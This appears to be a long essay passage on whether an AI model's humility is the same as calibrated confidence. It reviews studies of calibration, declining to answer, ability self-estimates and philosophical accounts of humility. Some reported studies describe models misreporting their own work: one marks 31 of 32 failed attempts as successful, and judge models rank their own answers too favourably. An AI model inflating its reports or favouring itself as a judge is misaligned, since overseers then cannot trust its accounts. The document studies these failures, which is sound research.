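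Finally, measuring calibration requires knowing which answers were right. This is easy with multiple-choice questions but much harder with the free text that people usually want from a chatbot. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends grouping answers that mean the same thing and breaking long responses into separate factual claims that researchers can check one at a time. This works for a biography or a summary of a court case, but less well for advice on how to comfort a friend, where two very different replies may both be good and no later event will show which was correct. Most of the estimates that interested Richards, such as how much a philosopher's article matters, are similarly hard to check.

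### Reading a model's confidence

Besides the outcomes, calibration needs a number for the model's confidence, and researchers have three main ways of getting one.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can multiply the probabilities of an answer's tokens to get the probability of the whole answer. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72. Longer answers tend to have lower products, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is about 0.85 in this example.

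However, this is only the probability of a particular wording. A model may produce "Canberra" half the time and "It's Canberra" the other half, so neither wording has a high probability even though the model always names the same capital. Hu and colleagues add that training on human feedback often distorts token probabilities.

A second method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 18 of 20 replies name Canberra, the model's confidence is 90%. This handles differences in wording if someone groups the replies by meaning, but it takes twenty times as much computation. It also measures consistency instead of truth, so a model that has absorbed a popular misconception may repeat it in all 20 replies and score 100% confidence.

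The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with commercial models whose token probabilities are secret, and the percentage is the kind of confidence that users see. But the percentage is generated text, and it can depend on how the question is phrased. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares all three kinds of confidence with a fourth, the hedging words in the answer, such as "probably".

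These methods can give very different results for the same answers. In a test of small open models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than average token probability. On a multiple-choice test, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated in English, but in African languages the expected calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities.

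*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compares models' stated confidence with the token probability of their answers. Kim and Kang tested five open models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on four datasets, for 20 model-dataset pairs. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. Average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 pairs, this change reversed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated.

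Their results also show that very different confidence scores can have nearly the same expected calibration error. Token confidence had an average error of 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the longer prompt, but it was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the longer prompt. The longer prompt also raised the AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757, so token confidence was noticeably better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, even though the answers were the same.

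It makes little sense to call a model calibrated without saying which kind of confidence is meant. For questions about humility, the stated percentage seems closest to a self-estimate, because it is at least a report about whether the answer is right. A token probability, like a person's hesitation in speech, is a fact about how the words are produced.

### LifeEval and the effect of difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested how models' stated confidence changes with the difficulty of the question. The researchers registered their plans in advance and gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Five of the sets already existed, and the researchers built the sixth, LifeEval, to make questions harder without changing their subject.

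Each LifeEval question gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a 25-year-old man, a model might guess 78 and give a 35% probability of being within five years.

The researchers then calculated the true probability from US government life tables. For every age in the range, they multiplied the chance of living to that age by the chance of dying at it, then added up the results. Their registered plan had been to mark each guess right or wrong. The change was an improvement because it let them compare each stated probability directly with the correct one. They could also use the tables to measure difficulty exactly, as the probability that the best possible guess would be right.

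When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long called this pattern in people the hard-easy effect, and it also appeared in the quizzes that Don Moore, one of the researchers, had studied with Paul Healy.

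The models' guesses were about equally good, but their calibration differed greatly. Claude Haiku 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had average success probabilities of 53.0% and 53.8%. Haiku's average confidence was 79.8% and hardly changed with question difficulty. Gemini's was 53.4%, and its expected calibration error was only 0.025. Memorization may have helped Gemini, since 71% of its responses showed strong signs that it had memorized the life tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, which showed such signs in only one response, had an error of 0.040. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

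Over all six sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The researchers conclude that language models, like people, are overconfident, but they attribute this partly to how hard some of their questions were. On science questions, o3 was right 98% of the time with an average confidence of 83%. On logic problems from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. On a test with more science and less logic, the models could have been underconfident. Flanagan's claim that most people are "immodest overestimators" has the same weakness.

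### Declining to answer

A model can also show its limits by not answering. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) measured this separately from calibration in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*. In August 2026 they put 3,000 questions to 14 models with extended reasoning switched off. A quarter of the questions were about invented people, places or works, and a quarter were about events after the model's training data ended. The rest asked for very obscure facts or for a value the researchers had blacked out of a document.

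The restraint score was the share of questions that the model declined to answer or hedged on, and calibration was measured only on the answers it gave without hedging.

| Model | Declined or hedged | Unqualified false answers | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 0.14 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 0.74 |

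Claude 4.5 Haiku held back more than any other model, but its confidence was a poor guide to whether the answers it did give were correct. GPT-5.4-mini gave an unqualified false answer to most of the questions, yet had the second-best calibration of the 14 models. Across all the models, restraint and calibration had a correlation of 0.33, but with so few models the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.20 to 0.67. The study therefore shows that a model can have one without the other, but not whether the two usually go together.

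The calibration errors are large because the questions were so hard to answer correctly. Even the second-lowest error, 0.37, is higher than version C's. If a question is about an invented institute, any substantive answer is false, so a model that gives one is calibrated only if it assigns that answer 0% confidence.

The restraint figures should be treated with some caution because a program with fixed rules sorted the responses. When two people independently sorted 560 of them, they agreed closely with each other but less well with the program, which understated restraint by about 14 points on average. The size of its errors also varied between model families.

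The researchers told the models to report a confidence of 0 when they didn't answer. The models often ignored this instruction, and Claude 5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Haiku tended to report values such as 95% after declining. These numbers probably reflected the models' confidence in the decision to decline. The researchers were right to leave them out, because a confidence figure can be calibrated only if it is attached to a claim that could turn out true or false.

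Calibration also does not determine when a model should decline to answer. Version B could answer all 100 questions or only the 50 on which its confidence is 90%, and be calibrated either way. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) treat confidence as an input to a separate decision about whether to answer. Their method tells a model how many points it will receive for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know", and adds some principles about truthfulness and humility. They compared it on GPT-5 mini with a simple rule that withholds the answers with the lowest stated confidence. Both methods let through 56% of the answers to a set of factual questions. I-CALM had the lower calibration error, 0.104 against 0.172, but its choices about what to withhold were slightly worse, as 35.5% of the answers it let through were wrong, compared with 32.3% under the simple rule.

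### Single answers from newer models

Developers seldom publish calibration figures for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI had published some for GPT-4. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from outside researchers, who usually test one narrow task.

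Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, showed 198 portraits to 19 models and asked whether each was a real photograph. Most of the 14 models they tested in June 2026 were overconfident, one by 29 points. Of the five they added in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Both were more confident when right than when wrong, but only by 8.5 and 9.3 points, compared with 19 points for version B.

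In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a short quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% of the answers right and Gemini got 84%. Someone using both models couldn't tell from their stated confidence which one to trust. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident again, with 97% accuracy and 89% confidence.

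In other studies, the newest models do worse. In the study of models that judge whether texts contain false claims, the two GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident than the decision models. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometry. The model solved far fewer than it had predicted, although it was still fairly good at assigning higher confidence to the ones it solved (AUROC 0.714).

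*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age from a piece of writing. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was just 0.12. Confidence had no detectable relation to correctness for DeepSeek V4 or for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was well calibrated on portraits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Each model tended to stay within its own narrow range of percentages, so stated confidence was a much better clue to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

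## The argument that a humble language model is a calibrated one

Researchers can measure how closely a language model's confidence matches its results. If being humble is a matter of judging oneself accurately, such measurements may already show how humble a model is. The argument for that view goes as follows:

1. Humility is accurate self-assessment.
2. The self-assessment of a language model is its confidence in its own answers.
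3. Accurate confidence is calibrated confidence.
4. So humility in a language model is calibrated confidence.

The argument works only if "is" means the same thing in every line. If humility requires something besides accurate self-assessment, such as respect for other people, the argument can show at most that a humble model must be calibrated, and a calibrated model might still not be humble. To show that humility in a model is only calibration, a defender must show that humility is only accurate self-assessment, that a model's self-assessment is only its confidence in its answers, and that accuracy is only calibration. "Whether an accurate self-estimate is enough for humility" tests the first claim, and "Judging an answer, an ability and one's own worth" tests the second. The third is false as stated, although a defender can repair it.

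### Humility as proper belief

The idea that humility is accuracy has support outside philosophy. The psychologist Robert Emmons wrote that to be humble "is to have an accurate opinion of oneself", not a low one. In *Intellectual Humility* (2015), Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues quote this line alongside Richards but disagree with both.

The argument gets better support from work on intellectual humility, which is humility about one's beliefs, knowledge and reasoning. Several writers think intellectual humility is being neither too sure nor too unsure of what one believes. Samuelson and Church (2020), in *Humility in Personality and Positive Psychology*, suggest that humility in general might be intellectual humility applied to one's beliefs about oneself. A pianist would then be humble about her playing if she were neither too sure nor too unsure of her beliefs about it. Samuelson and Church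 call the proposal "fairly radical" and do not insist on it, but it would connect humility about talents and achievements with the kind of belief that calibration measures.

Samuelson, Jarvinen and colleagues (2015), in *Implicit theories of intellectual virtues and vices*, place intellectual humility between claiming to know more than one's evidence merits and claiming to know less. They sum it up as "holding a belief with the firmness merited". If firmness means degree of confidence, this is very close to calibration. Someone who is 70% sure whenever her evidence makes a claim 70% likely will be right about 70% of those claims, unless the evidence is systematically misleading. Alfano, Iurino and colleagues (2017), in *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, similarly interpret an earlier paper by Samuelson and Church as saying that humility fine-tunes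 both a person's credences (how strongly she believes things) and her inquiries.

But firmness can also mean resistance to change, which is different from confidence. A statistician who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and a child who has just picked it up may both give heads a probability of 50%. Those forecasts would get the same calibration score, even though five heads in a row might change the child's mind but not the statistician's.

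Church helped to write the 2015 definition but later gave up the idea that humility depends on firmness in this sense. Church (2016), in *The Doxastic Account of Intellectual Humility*, imagines Tim, a hypochondriac who cannot help believing that his headaches come from an aneurysm, even though doctors have scanned his head and traced the pain to tension in his neck. Tim knows that he has no good reason for the belief and excellent reasons against it. He holds it much more firmly than he should, but Church does not think he is arrogant, because he is not mistaken about the evidence.

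Church therefore looks at how much "positive epistemic status" a person takes his beliefs to have. The term covers whatever makes a belief a good one to hold, such as evidence or justification. Church first says that a humble person attributes to each belief the status he ought to. Because attributing sounds like something people do only when they stop to reflect, he changes this to accurately *tracking* the status, which people can do without noticing.

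Church reaches the final version of his definition through a further case, in which Aaron buys a cordless phone because it has excellent reviews. Aaron doesn't know that the manufacturer has programmed bots to post four glowing reviews for every bad one. His belief that he has bought a good phone has much less support than he thinks, but Church doesn't want to call him arrogant for being the victim of a fraud. Church concludes that intellectual humility is accurately tracking what one could "non-culpably" take the status of one's beliefs to be. Church and Barrett give the same definition in *Intellectual Humility*.

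This last change separates humility from calibration. Suppose Aaron makes 100 purchases based on faked reviews, is 90% sure each product will be good, and gets only 40 good ones. His confidence is 50 points too high, but on Church's account he may be perfectly humble, since he had no way of knowing the reviews were fake. A language model trained on documents that someone had filled with convincing falsehoods would be in a similar position. A calibration test would count its errors against it, whereas Church would first ask whether the model could have known better, if that question makes sense for a model.

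Two psychologists, Don Davis and Joshua Hook, complained that Church's definition was too complex to measure. Church replied that virtues are complex, and that a definition chosen because it is easy to measure may not capture the virtue. Much of calibration's appeal as an account of humility in models is that researchers can measure it, so Church's warning applies to the researchers who would otherwise have most use for his definition.

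Church also considers a worry about people's ordinary idea of humility. Samuelson and colleagues asked 355 adults to list the characteristics of an intellectually humble, a wise or an intellectually arrogant person, and had further groups rate and sort the answers. The traits of the humble person concerned other people as well as knowledge. Church responds, in part, that accurate tracking may be only a necessary condition for humility, and that someone could add a social condition. That concession would defeat the argument about language models, because a model could then be calibrated but not humble.

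Church's other response is to deny that humility needs a social side. He gives the example of an American who leaves a large tip in China, where Church has heard that tipping is an insult. The American may look like a jerk without being one, because he means well. But the example undermines Church's position, because the American's beliefs about tipping were wrong and only his goodwill towards the waiter clears him of arrogance.

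Allan Hazlett's 2012 account is further from calibration. He holds that intellectually humble people have proper attitudes about the standing of their beliefs, for example about whether a belief is reasonable or amounts to knowledge. Alfano and colleagues illustrate this with two equally well-informed people who disagreed in January 2016 about who would become US president. On Hazlett's view, the one who predicted Hillary Clinton could respond humbly without changing her prediction, as long as she accepted that hers was not the only reasonable position. A calibration score would depend only on how confident she was that Clinton would win. If she were 95% sure in many such disagreements and right in half of them, she would be badly calibrated, but the fault might lie in her predictions rather than her humility.

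Hazlett has since moved further from the view that humility is calibration. *False Intellectual Humility* defines intellectual humility as excellence in attributing intellectual weakness to oneself, at the right time and in the right way. Weakness here includes confusion and bad intellectual character as well as uncertainty, but a percentage attached to an answer can express only the uncertainty.

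### Whether proper belief is too general to be humility

Whitcomb and colleagues call the definition of humility as holding each belief as firmly as it merits a "nonstarter". They argue that believing as one ought is just believing virtuously or responsibly, which is too general to be the same thing as humility. A detective who gives a fingerprint exactly the weight it deserves is reasoning well, but few people would call her humble.

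Church answers that he does not mind if humility is a very broad virtue. He adds that his critics disagree about what he has mistaken for humility, since some say honesty and others accuracy or firmness. This second point is a weak defence, because critics can agree that his account does not describe humility while disagreeing about what it does describe.

A better reply narrows the definition. Suppose two detectives both suspect the gardener, but only one realises that her case rests on a single unreliable witness. She knows better how good her own grounds are, which is much closer to humility than skill with fingerprints is. Hazlett's 2012 account is about this kind of knowledge. Whitcomb and colleagues accept that it is not too general, but they offer counterexamples to it.

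Calibration is harder to narrow in the same way. A weather program can be well calibrated, and nobody thinks this makes it humble. If a language model answers "It will rain tomorrow", the probability that the answer is right is the probability of rain. It is therefore hard for a defender to distinguish the two cases by saying that the program's forecasts are about the weather while the model's confidence is about its own answers.

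### Writers who connect humility with calibration

The political philosophers Hannon and Kidd (2024) say in *Is Intellectual Humility Compatible with Political Conviction?* that humble citizens are better "epistemically calibrated", meaning that they assess evidence more accurately, form beliefs that fit it better, and have a truer sense of their own limits. Hannon and Kidd note that many philosophers and psychologists share this view.

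Hannon and Kidd argue that humility may weaken political conviction. Questions about health care or trade are so complicated that most citizens lack good evidence for any particular solution. Americans' opinions on abortion, gun control and the minimum wage also tend to go together, although the issues are logically independent. Someone who holds the usual combination has reason to suspect that some of her opinions came from loyalty rather than evidence. A well-calibrated citizen would therefore be less sure of them. Some of the studies that Hannon and Kidd cite found that humbler people held weaker political beliefs, but another found no difference.

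This is calibration in a looser sense than the statistical one, because nobody can count how often the opinions about reducing poverty that a citizen holds with 70% confidence turn out to be right. Hannon and Kidd also say that timid people lack confidence without being humble, so their view is closer to Church's than to Flanagan's.

On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, "humility" is a term of art for combating overconfidence and preparing for one's own mistakes. The forum's page on humility says that people should try to be calibrated about their fallibility, and it treats underconfidence as an equal error. But it also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2006 that to be humble is "to take specific actions in anticipation of your own errors". For Yudkowsky, someone who admits that she is fallible and does nothing about it is only boasting of her modesty. An engineer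 who correctly puts the chance of a flaw in her bridge at 5% and then skips the inspection is calibrated but not humble in this sense. The University of Notre Dame's *Project Overview*, which describes research on humility in science, likewise defines intellectual humility as accurate assessment shown in appropriate action.

Some evidence links thinking in probabilities to humility. *Intellectual humility and probabilistic belief* reports that people were humbler about the political and moral beliefs they held as probabilities than about those they held as simply true or false, even after the researchers allowed for how extreme the beliefs were. But people who thought in probabilities more often were not humbler overall, either in a student sample or in two nationally representative samples. The result concerns the form of a belief, and a person can hold a belief as a probability and still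 get the probability badly wrong.

AI researchers who write about humility also tend to ask for more than calibration. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) defines humility in medical AI as the capacity to recognise limitations, quantify uncertainty and defer appropriately to human experts. Its list of features includes calibrated confidence, but also detecting cases unlike the training data and referring difficult cases to a person.

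They illustrate the idea with HECTOR, a largely fictional system that examines the chest X-ray of a 78-year-old patient. It puts the probability of fluid in the lungs at 72%, marks a patch where its reading is uncertain, and includes a warning that it was trained mostly on younger people. From the warning, the doctor learns why the number might be unreliable for this patient, which the 72% alone does not show. The researchers also want a system to become more cautious as the possible harm increases. Calibration does not depend on harm, since a 72% diagnosis is equally well calibrated whether a mistake would waste the patient's afternoon or kill her.

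MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes a related framework from the same group, which includes a module called the Epistemic Virtue Score that checks a system's certainty. If the system's confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, it can flag the mismatch and ask for a particular test or a specialist's opinion. The check would not catch a system that was much less sure than its evidence warranted, so in practice it is closer to Flanagan's ban on overrating oneself than to calibration. Both publications describe designs, and neither reports a trial showing that doctors or patients do better with them.

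### Accurate confidence and calibrated confidence

Even if humility were only accurate self-assessment, calibration would not be enough. Samuelson and Church judge people one belief at a time. By that standard, a model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence is too sure of its weak answers and not sure enough of its strong ones, even though it is calibrated.

If a model reports 95% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right, a programmer can make it perfectly calibrated by subtracting 25 points from every figure. The model will give the same answers, and its confidence figures still won't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. If calibration were humility, subtracting 25 points would have made an arrogant model humble.

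Flanagan's condition is a different one. For answers with the same confidence p, it replaces the equals sign in the formula for calibration with "at least":

P(correct | confidence = p) ≥ p

In this form calibration is the stricter condition, since every calibrated model meets Flanagan's but a uniformly underconfident one meets only Flanagan's.

The relation changes if Flanagan's condition applies to each kind of answer separately. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, and a model gets 90% of those right and 50% of the others.

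| Reported confidence | Calibrated over the test | Overrates neither kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | Yes | No |
| 50% every time | No | Yes |
| 90% on easy questions, 50% on hard ones | Yes | Yes |

Neither condition implies the other, but a model that meets both must give every kind of answer exactly the confidence it merits. Calibration requires that, among answers with the same confidence, any overrating and underrating balance. If the model never overrates an answer, it cannot underrate one either, because nothing would balance the underrating.

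Flanagan's condition is also very easy to meet. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0% would never overrate itself, but it would be useless. A model that reports low confidence might also be insincere. Hazlett describes a politician who knew that a rumour about a rival was false but said only that it had no basis "as far as I know". Similarly, if a model reports 50% confidence when other measures put it at 90%, because its developers rewarded it for hedging, the report looks more like false modesty than real modesty.

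The definition of humility could require resolution as well as calibration, so that a model's confidence must also separate its right answers from its wrong ones. This would rule out a model that always reports its average accuracy. But resolution depends partly on how predictable the questions are. A model that predicts 100 tosses of a fair coin should give every prediction 50% confidence. Its resolution will then be zero, and any attempt to raise it would make the model overconfident. A calibrated model has perfect resolution only if it gives every right answer 100% confidence and every wrong answer 0%, which is hardly necessary for humility.

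A more careful repair requires calibration within every kind of question the model can tell apart. If it can distinguish easy questions from hard ones, its confidence has to match its results on each. If nothing available to it distinguishes one coin toss from another, 50% is the right figure for all of them. The requirement has to be limited to information available to the model. Someone who knows the capital of Australia can see that "Sydney" has no chance of being right, and by her standard a model that gives that answer any confidence at all overrates it. Church's clause about what a person could blamelessly believe serves a similar purpose in the case of Aaron and his phone.

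Researchers could test this, at least roughly, by checking whether a simple program that sees only a model's questions and answers predicts the model's errors better than the model's own confidence does. If it does, the model has probably failed to use information it had.

This repair makes the third premise plausible, but it changes the conclusion, which now says that a humble model gives each answer the confidence its information supports. That is almost the definition that Whitcomb and colleagues rejected as too general, so a defender has to explain why it describes humility and not simply good reasoning. She also has to disagree with Flanagan about a model that slightly underrates its answers. On her view it is to that extent less humble, whereas Flanagan would say only that it falls short of the ideal.

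## Judging an answer, an ability and one's own worth

The argument that a humble language model is a calibrated one depends on treating the model's confidence in its answers as its self-assessment. For a person, that would be a very narrow self-assessment. A surgeon who says she is 90% sure that her patient has appendicitis is giving an opinion about the patient. People call surgeons humble or arrogant because of their opinions about how good they are at surgery, whether their colleagues are better, and how much they themselves matter.

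A language model can also make all of these judgements. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a bug.

| Object of the self-estimate | Example | What would make it accurate | Can an outcome score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This answer | "This fix is 90% likely to work" | Giving the fix the confidence that the available information supports | Yes, over many fixes |
| Ability | "I can fix 60% of bugs like this" | Matching the success rate under stated conditions | Yes, with repeated attempts |
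| Comparison | "My fix is better than the other model's" | Ranking both fixes correctly by a fair standard | Sometimes |
| Importance or worth | "I matter as much as you do" | Being right about what has value | No |

A model can be right about one of these judgments and wrong about another. Suppose it is 70% confident in each of its fixes, and 70% of them work. It also assumes that a rival model succeeds 50% of the time, when the rival succeeds 80% of the time. The model is calibrated about its own answers, but it wrongly thinks it is better than the rival.

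A model's accuracy can differ even between the top two rows. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested models on tasks that required typing commands into a computer. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance of success before starting, then succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts. When it reviewed those attempts, it marked 31 of them as successful, so it overestimated its finished work far more than its ability.

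An estimate of ability also needs to include conditions, such as the number of attempts allowed. Another small model, Tmax-9B, solved 55.1% of the tasks in one test with a single attempt at each, but it solved 84.0% at least once when given 32 attempts per task. So "I can do this" may be true only if the model gets many tries.

### Predicting success before trying

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked each model how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks in a single attempt. Their instructions told the model not to solve the task yet and warned that a failure would be very costly. Separately, they had the model write the code. They switched off extended reasoning, because a model that had silently solved the task would be judging an answer rather than its ability.

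Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested predicted more successes than it achieved. Most could still predict which tasks they would solve better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at this, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, the model estimated its probability of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it was told whether its code had worked before it saw the next offer. The contracts used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, arranged in all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Half the contracts were therefore winnable. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, and accepting only the winnable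 ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

Experience helped some models much more than others. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing. Every model's average predicted chance of success stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it became more selective. It did not get better at telling winnable contracts from unwinnable ones, and its stated confidence fell only a little. Suppose a cautious model accepts only contracts it gives more than an 80% chance of success. If failure lowers its estimate for a typical contract from 85% to 75%, it will start declining such contracts, even though 75% is still far too high. Yudkowsky might call this model humble because it acts in anticipation of its own errors,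 but by Flanagan's condition it still overrates itself.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its confidence was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. If a model's estimated chance of success is 80%, the expected gain from a contract is 60 cents, so accepting looks sensible. But if its real chance is 40%, it will lose 20 cents on average because the estimate was wrong, even though the decision followed soundly from it.

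This is some evidence that a model's stated percentage is a real self-estimate, since it predicts what the model does. But the researchers had the model write its percentage immediately before its decision, so the number may have partly caused the decision. The test also didn't require much self-knowledge, because on each task the models had either all succeeded or all failed. A good general sense of which programming problems are hard would have been enough to make money.

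People usually learn how a job is going as they do it, and the researchers expected models to do the same. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 longer software tasks, with up to 70 commands or other tool calls per task, and asked for a new estimate after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would eventually solve, which at first made their estimates more informative. Then they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail too, and their estimates became less informative than at the start. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

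Other ways of measuring uncertainty have a similar problem. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several on five models doing long research tasks and found that they predicted failure poorly until the model had completed 80–90% of the task, when stopping would save little.

Newer models still overrate their abilities. Suvarna and colleagues asked GLM-5.2, a leading open model, and two much smaller models to predict their success before taking any action. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Tmax-9B overestimated by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All three lowered their predictions on the harder set, but not by enough.

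On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), while Qwen3.5-9B failed in all 32. An accurate estimate of ability therefore has to depend on the model as well as the task.

### Training a model to know what it can do

If models are bad at judging their abilities, developers could train them to do it better. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tried this with six small open models in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. Before answering a question, each model had to choose whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system.

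To find out which questions a model could solve, the researchers had it answer each one five times. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one answer was right. For multiple-choice science questions they required three right answers, because a model can easily get one right by guessing. They then used these results to train the model in different ways. The simplest was to show it each question with the correct decision and adjust it to produce that decision. Another was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote a short rationale and a decision, then received a reward if the decision was right and a penalty if it was wrong.

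With the simplest method, the models kept on average only 33.7% of their original problem-solving performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. A model's skill at mathematics and its skill at judging itself depend on the same billions of internal numbers, called weights, so training that improves one can ruin the other. With reinforcement learning, the models on average kept all of their original performance.

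The damage also makes the self-assessment false. Suppose a model can solve 80 questions out of 100, and training teaches it exactly which 80. If the same training leaves it able to solve only 11, it will be wrong about at least 69 of the questions it claims to be able to solve, because its self-assessment describes its abilities before training. Yang and colleagues therefore retested every model's abilities after training and compared its decisions with the new results. They scored the decisions from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to both choices. Reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score in mathematics from 0.51 to 0.80.

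A self-estimate can also become accurate because the ability changes to fit it. If training destroyed all of a model's skill and taught it to hand over every question, its self-assessment would be perfect. Similarly, a pianist who underrates herself could make her low opinion true by giving up practice. If humility is only a match between estimate and ability, she has become just as humble as a pianist who learned how well she played, yet few people would think that getting worse had made her humbler.

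A model can also be right about its overall ability without knowing which questions it can solve. After one of the other kinds of training, the same Qwen3 model chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions itself, and it could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, slightly fewer than if it had always chosen to solve the question. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its decisions were right.

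The models may have learned about themselves or only about which questions are hard. Yang and colleagues compared two Qwen3 models with an unrelated model, OLMoE, on 722 programming problems. The Qwen3 models' decisions tracked their own success rates even after the researchers controlled for OLMoE's (partial correlations of 0.22 to 0.32). The decisions were only weakly correlated with OLMoE's success rates after the researchers controlled for the Qwen3 models' own (0.04 to 0.09). This suggests some knowledge specific to the model, although a comparison with a model closer to Qwen3 in training and ability would be a harder test.

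### Ranking one's own work

Developers often use language models to grade other models' work, and sometimes a model grades its own work too. Many researchers have reported that models rate their own output too favourably, a bias called self-preference. But a model that ranks its own answer first may be right, just as the fastest runner in the world is right to think that nobody is faster.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked each question's eight answers without knowing which model had written which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did, and all eight models favoured their own answers.

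The average ranks below follow from the results that the researchers report, with 1 as the best possible rank and 8 as the worst.

| Model | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank the others gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, and most of that high ranking was justified, because the other models also ranked its answers best overall. They placed its answers second on average, so the difference of 0.97 between its ranking and theirs was close to the largest possible, about 1. Part of that difference may reflect the other judges' bias, because whenever one of them wrongly put its own answer first, it pushed Claude Opus 5 down a place. GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer case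 of overrating, because it usually placed its own answers first or second, while the others placed them in the middle.

Qwen 3.8 27B favoured itself slightly but still ranked its answers near the bottom, so it would have seemed humble to someone who looked only at how often each model preferred its own answer.

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. It seems to have marked strictly overall, but more strictly when the answers weren't its own. Moore and Healy found the reverse in people after hard quizzes: they overestimated their own scores but believed they had done worse than others.

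All these comparisons use the other models as the standard. The researchers had not finished checking the rankings against doctors' judgements, so the results show that the models disagreed about their own work, but not which models were right.

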